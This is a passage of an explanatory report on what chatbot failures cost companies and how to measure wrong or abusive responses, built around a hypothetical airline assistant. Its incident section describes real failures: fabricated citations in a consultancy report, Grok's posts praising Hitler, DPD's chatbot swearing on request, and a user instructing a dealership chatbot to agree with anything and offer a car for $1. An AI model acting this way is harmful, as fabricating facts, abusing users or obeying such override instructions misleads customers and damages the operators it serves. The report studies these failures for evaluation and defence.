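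In the case of Deloitte Australia, a person passed the language model's text on to the client. The Australian government had paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the report appeared in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed the use of a language model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

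Deloitte's refund is a definite cost, but it compensates the client for poor work and does not measure lost trust. Lost trust would show up in later contracts, but a government awards those for many reasons. Deloitte also had weeks to check the references before delivering the report, whereas the hypothetical airline has a second or two before its customer sees a response.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

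On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, published posts praising Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in some of them. Its developer, xAI, deleted posts and restricted the chatbot. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed a software change, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok mirror users' posts, including extremist ones.

*Your Chatbot Is a Liability*, by Exec x AI, lists the consequences. xAI lost a contract with the General Services Administration, which buys for American federal agencies, and Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X. Poland reported xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey restricted access to Grok.

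The posts praising Hitler did less lasting damage to xAI than this suggests. Yaccarino resigned the day after them but did not mention them as a reason. On July 14, less than a week after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The General Services Administration reached an agreement with the company in September. The posts may well have delayed that agreement by some weeks, but they did not drive away the federal government, the company's largest potential customer, for long.

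### What Bard's answer cost

The usual example of an expensive wrong answer comes from Google's chatbot Bard. In an advertisement Google posted in February 2023, someone asks Bard which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answers, among other things, that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but astronomers had photographed such a planet with a telescope in Chile in 2004. On February 8, after the press had noticed the error, shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9%, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. A Google spokesperson said the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing.

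TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* (2023) suggests that the answer might not have been a mistake. The sentence can be read as being about the first such pictures that this particular telescope took. The answer alone also probably did not cost Alphabet $100 billion. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after AI Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) gives a second reason for the fall, a Google event that failed to impress, and describes a broader worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that its shares rose about 3% while Alphabet's fell. Investors may have cared much less about telescopes than about whether Google had rushed its response to Microsoft. By early April, Alphabet's share price had returned to its earlier level.

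Exec x AI, which sells chatbot testing, claims that 24 chatbot failures destroyed more than $190 billion in shareholder value, but it does not itemise the total. If the press reports are right, Bard accounts for $100 billion of it. Alphabet lost roughly another $90 billion on February 26, 2024, amid a controversy over historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator. Those two one-day losses at Alphabet would leave very little of the total for the other 22 failures. The firm's table of fines and damage lists only two amounts, penalties of €5 million and €4 million.

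### Event studies

An event study is a more careful way to estimate how news affected a share price. Economists estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract the expected movement from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return.

Suppose the airline's shares fall 3% on the day a screenshot spreads, while the market falls 1%. If the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, the expected change is −1.2% and the abnormal return is −1.8%. If the airline's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on ordinary days, a fall of this size is common, and we can't tell whether the screenshot caused it. Averaging over many independent events reduces this noise. With 120 events, the standard deviation of the average is 2/√120, or about 0.18 points, so an average loss of half a percent would stand out. With five events, it is about 0.9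 points, which is too large to detect such a loss.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' market value. Small firms lost proportionately more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. This is the best evidence that investors care about incorrect output, although the sample covers AI services in general, not only chatbots.

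*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) studied five American banks and financial firms and found a much larger average loss of 21.04%. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Event studies of cyberattacks typically find losses of around 1%, so a typical loss of 21% would be extraordinary. With only five firms, one collapse could produce that average. If one firm fell by 85% and the other four by 5% each, the average would also be 21%. The firms with AI incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy, so they may have been in trouble for other reasons.

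For comparison, Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, studied 44,859 news items about corporate environmental, social and governance misconduct and found losses of up to $89.78 million. This is less than a thousandth of the figure for Bard, but Alphabet is so large that it loses billions even on an ordinary bad day.

A competitor's gains can distort this calculation. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, uses the rival chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, and Intel appears to have lost more than it did when measured against that index. The same would happen to an estimate for Bard that used a technology index containing Microsoft.

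### Failures that never become public

All these studies start from failures that somebody reported, so they can miss many others. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) searched financial regulators' websites for trading errors by AI-driven systems and found 20, none of which appeared in any of four well-known AI incident databases. Larger collections have a similar bias because they depend heavily on the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose. It draws on three databases, one of which is compiled by grouping news reports.

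Selection distorts the estimates in two directions. A publicised failure probably costs much more on average than an ordinary one. The hypothetical airline's assistant gives 120,000 incorrect responses a year, and if two of them reach the newspapers, those two are not typical. The estimates also miss the customer who gets a wrong answer, says nothing and books elsewhere next time, because newspapers do not report such cases.

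Internal records can reveal such quiet losses. McLemore and Mihov studied operational losses at American bank holding companies and found that banks that invested more in AI had higher losses, from both small frequent incidents and rare severe ones. The association is stronger at banks with weak risk management. But these losses include fraud and system failures, so they are weak evidence of damage to trust.

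The airline could measure lost custom itself. Of the 50,000 customers who ask about the refund period each month, 2,500 get the wrong answer, and which customers do is largely a matter of chance. If 40% of those given the right answer book again within a year, compared with 37% of those given the wrong one, the difference is about three times what chance would typically produce. The airline could then estimate what an incorrect response costs before any scandal occurs.

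### Whom consumers blame

Psychological experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who reads about which failure. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) told some participants that an algorithm had made a mistake and others that a person had made the same one. In one experiment, 251 adults read about a defect in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control. They rated the brand more favorably if they were told that an algorithm was at fault (4.59 on average) than if they were told that employees were (4.17). In another, participants could donate part of their 150-cent payment to charity through a company that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave 20.71 cents on average if the error was an algorithm's and 7.84 cents if it was a person's.

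Srinivasan and Abi propose that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they see less of a mind in it. If so, the leniency should shrink when the algorithm seems more human, and in their experiments it disappeared.

| What participants read about | Plain algorithm | Algorithm with the added feature | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses; the algorithm has the name "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
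| Offensive posts on Twitter; the algorithm learns from data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Bad fashion advice; the algorithm interacts with the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 without interaction, 3.48 with it |

A customer service assistant often has a name, always learns from data, and interacts with customers by definition. The airline should therefore not expect customers to be very lenient with its assistant, even though the paper's main finding is that consumers forgive algorithms more readily.

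Later research partly contradicts this. Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, ran three experiments on restaurant reservations and doctors' appointments, with 641 participants in total. Participants wanted to avoid the brand more after a chatbot's failure than after a person's. This effect was strongest for chatbots with few human features, and it was stronger for more critical services. Kuanr and colleagues therefore advise companies to make chatbots more human-like. But De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, lists harsher judgment of humanised AI among five common consumer attitudes. Another of the five is that one failure reduces trust in other AI systems too, so a competitor's mistake may reduce trust in a company's own AI.

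The two sets of experiments differ in design, which may explain their conflicting results. Srinivasan and Abi's participants mostly read about a company's mistake as news, while Kuanr and colleagues studied people who needed a booking. A human agent who fails can still try something else, but a failed chatbot may leave the customer stuck. Beauchamp's trouble with DPD began in a similar way, when the chatbot could neither help nor find someone who could. In both sets of experiments, participants mostly reported their attitudes shortly after an imagined or staged failure, so neither shows how many customers a real company would lose.

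Srinivasan and Abi also tested what a company should say after an algorithm's error. Participants rated Fiat Chrysler higher when it promised more technological supervision (4.71) than when it promised more supervision by managers (4.13). This is one experiment about cars, but it suggests that promising human review may reassure customers less than companies expect.

### Responses that a user provoked

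A chatbot's swearing can damage a company's reputation even when the customer asked for it. Beauchamp told DPD's chatbot to swear, was neither deceived nor hurt when it did, and posted its reply with a laughing emoji. But an employee who swore at a customer on request would still be in trouble, and readers of a screenshot mainly see the company's name above the text. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated explanation, classifies the case as reputational harm to the company even though Beauchamp was testing the chatbot's limits.

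Whether a user provoked the response matters more in law than for reputation. In late 2023 a software engineer instructed the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything a customer said, and then got it to offer a new car for $1 as "a legally binding offer". The resulting post received over 20 million views, according to Exec x AI. Moffatt won against Air Canada partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. A customer who dictated the answer could hardly argue that relying on it was reasonable.

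Whether a provoked response counts as a failure therefore depends on which harm the company wants to prevent. For legal claims based on reliance, the airline can largely disregard a false promise that a user deliberately got the assistant to make. For its reputation, it should count any response it would be ashamed to see in a newspaper, whoever asked for it. A mildly critical poem about the airline might pass that standard, but a racist one would not. The case for counting provoked responses is even stronger when they are public, as Grok's posts were. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, but most people who read the posts had not prompted them.

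However, the airline should keep provoked failures out of its ordinary failure rate, because a combined rate would not accurately describe either normal use or attacks. Its rate of one toxic response in 100,000 applies to customers using the assistant normally. If testers try 1,000 times to make it swear and succeed 50 times, the resulting 5% depends on how skilled and persistent they were.

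## Correctness: what counts as a wrong response and how to find one

The airline has to define "incorrect" before it can know that 1% of its assistant's responses are incorrect. A response can be false even if it agrees with every document the model received, and an entirely true response can still mislead the customer.

### Four standards

An evaluator can hold a response to at least four standards:

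- **True of the world.** Things are as the response describes them.
- **Grounded.** The documents that the system received support every claim in the response.
- **Consistent with policy.** The response offers the customer what the company really offers, under the rules in force that day.
- **Complete.** The response includes every condition that would change what this customer does.

Suppose the airline gives a full refund to customers who book at least seven days before the flight and cancel within 24 hours of booking. The customers in the table fly in three months unless the table says otherwise.

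| Response | True | Grounded | Consistent with policy | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The refund period is 24 hours", although the search found only passages about baggage | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The refund period is 48 hours", copied from last year's fare rules | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The refund period is 24 hours", to a customer who flies tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "If we cancel your flight, you are entitled only to a voucher", copied from a company policy that breaks the law | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

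The ungrounded "24 hours" does no harm to the customer who reads it, but the model had no source for it and may well produce "48 hours" for the next customer. The response based on outdated fare rules is grounded but wrong. A checker that compares it with last year's document will pass it every time, so groundedness is weak evidence of correctness unless the airline keeps its documents current. The voucher response would be wrong in the European Union, for example, where passengers can choose a refund if the airline cancels their flight.

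A promise such as "I'll waive the fee for you" doesn't describe anything, so it is neither true nor false when the assistant writes it, and reviewers can judge it only by the policy standard.

For responses about its own fares, the airline should care most about whether they match its policy and are complete. For statements about the law or airports, it should check whether they are true. Groundedness matters mainly because software can test it in a second or two using only the documents. Completeness is the hardest to check automatically because the checker has to know the customer's circumstances, here the departure date. One crude solution is to list the conditions that responses on each topic must include, such as the seven-day condition whenever a response mentions the refund period.

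### When the model declines to answer

Declining to answer is a separate outcome from giving a true or false answer, and it can be right or wrong depending on the question. If a customer asks whether next Tuesday's flight will be late, the model should decline to predict, because nobody knows yet. But it should answer a question about the refund period, where "please contact our staff" would be unhelpful, though not false.

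Suppose the airline tests two versions of its assistant on 1,000 questions. The old version gives 950 correct responses and 10 incorrect ones, and declines 40 times. The new one gives 795 correct and 5 incorrect, and declines 200 times. The new version cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, but it sends 160 more customers in every thousand to the staff. Reporting only the failure rate would hide those extra referrals, while reporting only the share of correct responses would make the new version look much worse than it is.

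Most published tests of language models report only the share of correct responses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers who select and tune their models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

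OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter article on the same argument, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by correct answers, the older o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

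Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how sure it has to be. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so it pays to answer only above the required confidence. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

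The airline can use the same formula to decide how sure its assistant should be before answering. In the earlier example, 2,500 customers a month read "48 hours" and 100 of them lost $400 each, an average of $16 per wrong answer. If a correct answer saves the airline a $4 telephone call, a wrong one costs four times what a correct one saves. Solving t/(1 − t) = 4 gives a threshold of 0.8. The $16 counts only refund claims, so the airline might reasonably set the threshold higher.

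The argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper proves only that guessing maximises the score under such grading. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether training models under their proposed scoring reduced hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes hallucination partly to benchmarks, but adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to cautious ones, so training on their ratings would encourage bluffing even if every benchmark changed.

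Some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from a large body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates, although it can't do very much.

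The airline also cannot rely on the model to flag its guesses with words like "probably". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no such hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but blocking every hedged response would still let most errors through.

### Testing one refund answer

A customer who paid $400 by card asks about cancelling. The assistant responds: "You can cancel within 24 hours of booking and get your $400 back. The money will reach your card within five working days. This applies to all our flights." The response contains two errors. The fare rules promise a refund to the original method of payment within seven working days, not five, and only for flights at least seven days away, not all flights.

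The simplest check is a fixed rule. A program extracts every price, date and period from the response and compares it with a table of permitted values. It would find "five working days" where the table has seven, and block the response. Such rules are fast, inexpensive to run and consistent, but they catch only the errors the programmer foresaw. This one would miss "all our flights", which contains no number. It would also pass "up to 24 hours before departure", which is seriously wrong but contains the right number, unless it also checked the surrounding words.

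Another method is to compare the response with a reference answer that an expert wrote beforehand. The comparison has to be about meaning, because a wrong response can share more words with the reference than a correct one does. If the reference is "You have 24 hours", the wrong response "You have 48 hours" shares three of its four words, while the correct response "Cancel by this time tomorrow" shares none. Evaluators therefore often have a second language model make the comparison, which introduces errors of its own. Reference answers suit a release test, where the airline chooses the questions. They are of little use as a run-time check, because customers ask questions that have no reference answer.

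#### Splitting the response into claims

A long response can be right in one part and wrong in another, so a checker can split it into separate claims and look for a passage that supports each one.

| Claim | What the documents contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking | 24 hours (fare rules) | Supported |
| The refund is $400 | $400 paid (booking record) | Supported |
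| The money goes to the customer's card | Original method of payment (fare rules); card (booking record) | Supported |
| It arrives within five working days | Seven working days (fare rules) | Contradicted |
| This applies to all flights | Only flights at least seven days away (fare rules) | Contradicted |

If the fare rules didn't mention how long a refund takes, the verdict on the fourth claim would be "not mentioned". The claim might still be true, but the response would not be grounded.

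Three of the five claims have support, so some tools would report a groundedness of 60%. That number is not much use for deciding whether to send the response, since one false claim can be enough to cost the customer money. It is safer to fail the whole response if any claim fails. Long responses are riskier than short ones because they contain more claims. If each claim is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a response with five claims is entirely right 95% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 82%.

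Splitting a response into claims can also introduce errors. The claim "This applies to all our flights" can't be checked until the checker has worked out what "this" refers to. If a response reads "you get a full refund if your flight leaves in seven days or more", a careless split drops the condition and produces the claim "you get a full refund", so the checker rejects a correct response. A response can also mislead even if each of its claims passes the check, so a separate test for completeness is still needed.

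#### How well groundedness checkers work

A large language model, or a smaller one trained for the task, usually judges each claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built a small one in *MiniCheck*. On a collection of tests where people had marked which claims a document supported, it did about as well as GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, at a four-hundredth of the cost. But both had a balanced accuracy of only about 75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

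In *FaithBench* (2025), Bao, Li and colleagues collected summaries on which well-known checkers had disagreed, and had experts mark the unsupported statements. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, and even the best checkers were right only about half the time. A checker that fails on these cases can still do well on ordinary ones, but an airline that tests a checker only on easy examples will overestimate it. The checkers in both papers also rely on models from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are much stronger, so these figures are more useful as a reason to test a checker on one's own documents than as an estimate of how it will perform.

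Evaluators now also grade finished work on groundedness. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal tasks that compares everything a model delivers with the source documents. According to the overview on the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The airline needs the same all-or-nothing rule for its refund answers.

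#### Searching for outside evidence

If the company's documents do not settle a claim, a checker can search the internet for evidence. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, had a language model split long responses into individual facts and check each one on Google. Its verdicts matched those of paid human raters for 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the model correct in 76.

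This method suits claims about the outside world, such as whether an airport has a train station. It is unsuitable for checking the refund period. The airline's own rules are the authority on that, and a search may mislead by turning up a travel blog that still gives last year's 48 hours. Five such blogs are hardly better evidence than one, since they may all have copied from the same source. A search also makes the customer wait longer.

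### Asking the same question ten times

Unlike these methods, repeated sampling doesn't need anything outside the model to compare the response with. The checker asks the model the same question several times and sees whether the answers agree, on the theory that a model without the relevant knowledge will guess differently each time. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but even a checker who didn't know that could tell from the disagreement that at least two were wrong.

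The difficulty is that correct answers can also differ in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. "You have 24 hours" and "you have one day" imply each other, while "you have 24 hours" and "you have 48 hours" do not. The checker then calculates the semantic entropy:

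H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over all groups. Suppose that of ten answers to the refund question, seven mean 24 hours, two mean 48 hours and one means seven days. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of about 0.80. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each meant something different. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all meant 24 hours.

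The airline could decline to answer, or pass the question to staff, whenever the entropy exceeds some threshold. But the entropy describes the question rather than any particular response, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop all ten of these answers, including the seven correct ones. The check can also miss a wrong response. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers to the refund question are "48 hours" and the rest are correct. If one customer gets "48 hours" and the checker draws ten fresh answers, the chance that all ten mean 24 hours is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If they do, the entropy is 0, and a checker that uses only entropy lets the wrong response through. The airline should therefore also check whether the response it is about to send belongs to the largest group.

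For some questions, software can do the grouping without a judgment about meaning. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) had two language models write 100 programs for each task, ran them all on the same inputs, and grouped the programs whose outputs were identical. Their system returned a program only if the largest group was big enough, and otherwise declined to answer. On one set of programming problems, this reduced the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to 2%. With a stricter threshold they found no errors, but the system answered only 15.6% of the tasks. The airline could reduce each refund answer to a number of hours and compare the numbers.

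#### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling cannot find an error that the model makes every time. If last year's fare rules are still in the document collection, all ten answers may be "48 hours", which gives an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for confabulations, their term for arbitrary errors, which tend to vary from one answer to the next.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several methods tell wrong answers from right ones, both when a model's errors vary between samples and when they are self-consistent. An error counted as self-consistent if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Each method was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing at random scores 0.5. For one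 model on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance.

In Tan and colleagues' comparison, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be mostly self-consistent ones, which sampling misses. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use, which seems reasonable only if another check catches the self-consistent errors.

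Models that reason step by step before answering may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two open models on five sets of problems, with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of a majority vote. A company that switches to a reasoning model will therefore probably get fewer errors, but its sampling check may catch a smaller share of them.

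A different model is often a better check than another sample from the same model. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one model made self-consistent errors, and found that a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A second model would help the airline if its first model has learned something false, but not if the error comes from last year's fare rules, because both models would read the same outdated page. Ravuri and Amarasinghe report that the few errors left in their experiment came from misreading the task, a mistake that can be the same in every sample.

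Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Ten extra answers for each of the airline's 1,000,000 monthly responses would add 10,000,000 answers a month. Checking only the 50,000 refund questions would reduce that to 500,000.

### How often current models guess

The best-known recent measurements of guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. The questions have short, exact answers that normally only an expert would know. The model gets no documents or search tool and is told that declining is better than being wrong. Another language model sorts each answer into one of four classes. For the heating value of a type of coal, for example, "24.8" is correct, and "25" is partially correct because it lacks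 the requested decimal place. "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partially correct and unattempted answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of the responses that weren't fully correct were incorrect answers, not that half of all the model's answers were incorrect.

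By this measure, a model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves, even if it gives no more false answers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If its successor answers the 40 declined questions correctly and gets the same 10 wrong, the rate rises to 100%.

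The net score avoids this problem. It is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a threshold of 0.5. Its weakness is that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

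Models from late 2026 do much better, even though their version of the test should be harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) with the benchmark's current leaderboard. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

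| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the highest score, but its failures are usually wrong guesses. Gemini 4 Argon answers far fewer questions correctly but rarely makes anything up. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October. GPT-6.2 Astra also answers more questions correctly than any model except Claude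 Fable 5.2, so its higher rate does not by itself show that it gives more false answers.

None of these numbers predicts the airline's failure rate, since its assistant answers fairly simple questions and is given the fare rules. They are more informative about what happens when the search finds nothing relevant. In that case, a model that tends to guess is more likely to invent a refund period, while one that tends to decline is more likely to send the customer to the staff. A company that fears false promises more than unanswered questions may therefore prefer Gemini 4 Argon's tendency to decline over greater knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, so the airline should test its assistant with exactly the settings it will use.

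### Accusations against named people

False accusations can be very expensive, as the defamation cases show, and they are also the hardest errors to find. Suppose the airline's documents include a warning that police arrested Martin Kellner, a travel agent, for selling forged tickets. A customer asks whether another agent, Martin Keller, is trustworthy, and the assistant responds that police arrested Keller for selling forged tickets. (Both agents are invented.)

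Every method above could fail here. The fixed rules for prices and dates don't apply, and nobody has written a reference answer about Keller. A groundedness checker finds a passage that differs from the claim by one letter, and may treat the difference as a spelling mistake, which it often is in customers' messages. An internet search may also "correct" the spelling and return news reports about Kellner's arrest, which look like independent confirmation. Ten repeated samples will probably agree, because the model reads the same warning each time. The airline could run four checkers and still send the accusation, since all of them would confuse the two names.

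Matching the spelling exactly would solve this case, but two people can also have the same name. The checker needs a second identifier, such as a licence number, an employer or a town, that appears in both the customer's question and the document. If there isn't one, the assistant should ask which person the customer means. Models that answer without asking seldom point out the ambiguity unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* tested models on questions that didn't specify whom or what they were about. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They stated their assumption about whom or what the question meant, or mentioned that information was missing, in only 27 of 471 such answers.

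When a model has no document to work from, the risk comes from relying on what it learned in training. Famous people appear in the training text thousands of times, while a travel agent may appear once or never. Kalai and colleagues expect errors about people who appear that rarely. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral thesis and got three different titles, all wrong. An invented thesis title is harmless, but a model can invent a criminal conviction in the same way when it lacks facts about someone's life.

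A lack of evidence should also be handled differently when the claim is an accusation. The airline may let through an unconfirmed claim that an airport has a train station, but it has to withhold an unconfirmed claim that Keller is a criminal, since an innocent person will rarely have a web page stating that they have never forged a ticket. An accusation can also be wrong even when a source supports it. An accurate article about an arrest may mislead if a court later acquitted the person, and the Munich judges did not accept anonymous reviews as proof of what they alleged. The checker should therefore look for a court record or an official notice, not just any document that agrees, and for later news about the case.

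The airline can use a much simpler solution, a run-time check that blocks any response linking a name to a crime or to dishonesty and refers the customer to staff. This causes almost no false alarms, because very few customers need the assistant's opinion of a named person. A search company cannot do the same, because people search for names to find out whether they can trust someone, and some of the accusations are true.

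## Toxicity: what counts as an abusive response and how to find one

The false accusation against Martin Keller could get the airline sued, but a detector built to find abuse would probably miss it because it contains no rude words. With "You're an idiot", anyone can see what is wrong without checking the fare rules. Toxicity is difficult to check because people have to decide which responses count, and they disagree about what is abusive much more than about the refund period.

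### Competing definitions

In the best-known definition, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic French text, uses a wider definition that covers anything that can cause emotional or psychological distress, including explicit sexual content. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) divides toxicity into hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. A flirtatious remark about a customer's passport photo might therefore be toxic under the last two definitions and acceptable under the first.

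Researchers wrote most such definitions for comments between people, so the definitions fit a company's assistant imperfectly. In *ToxiFrench*, toxicity depends partly on the author's intent, and the annotators wondered whether an insult still counts as toxic when it is a reply to harassment. Nobody can establish what an assistant intended, and an airline can hardly excuse its assistant for being rude to a rude customer. It makes more sense for the airline to define toxicity by how a reasonable customer would take the response.

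People who work from the same definition of toxicity still disagree. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities hostile to AI, annotators applied Jigsaw's definition with additional rules for borderline posts. On a sample of polarized posts, their agreement before discussion was a kappa of 0.69. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two people would agree on half the posts by guessing and actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7. On a general sample the annotators agreed 97.7% of the time, but toxic posts were so rare there that people who marked everything harmless would have agreed even more often. The airline should therefore expect its reviewers to disagree about some responses, and should write down how they settle each disagreement.

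### Toxicity and its neighbours

Many products sell toxicity detection and several other things together as "safety". The airline needs to keep them separate because they require different checks.

| Response | Toxic | Hate speech | Profanity | False | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot. Read the fare rules." | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "People of your religion shouldn't be allowed on planes." | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
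| "Good news, your bloody suitcase has turned up!" | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| "You can pack spare lithium batteries in your checked suitcase." | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You can cancel within 48 hours." | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Hate speech usually means attacks on people because of a characteristic such as religion, race or disability, so it is narrower than toxicity. But under the guidelines in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), annotators typically count demeaning insults to any individual as hateful. This would probably include the first response in the table. A company comparing two "hate speech" detectors should check whether both detect the same thing.

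Profanity differs from toxicity because it depends on the words themselves rather than on what someone does with them. The airline may still want to ban swearing because it doesn't suit an airline. Dangerous advice is usually polite. Some of it is also false, as with the batteries, but accurate instructions for making a weapon are dangerous too.

### Cases that test the definition

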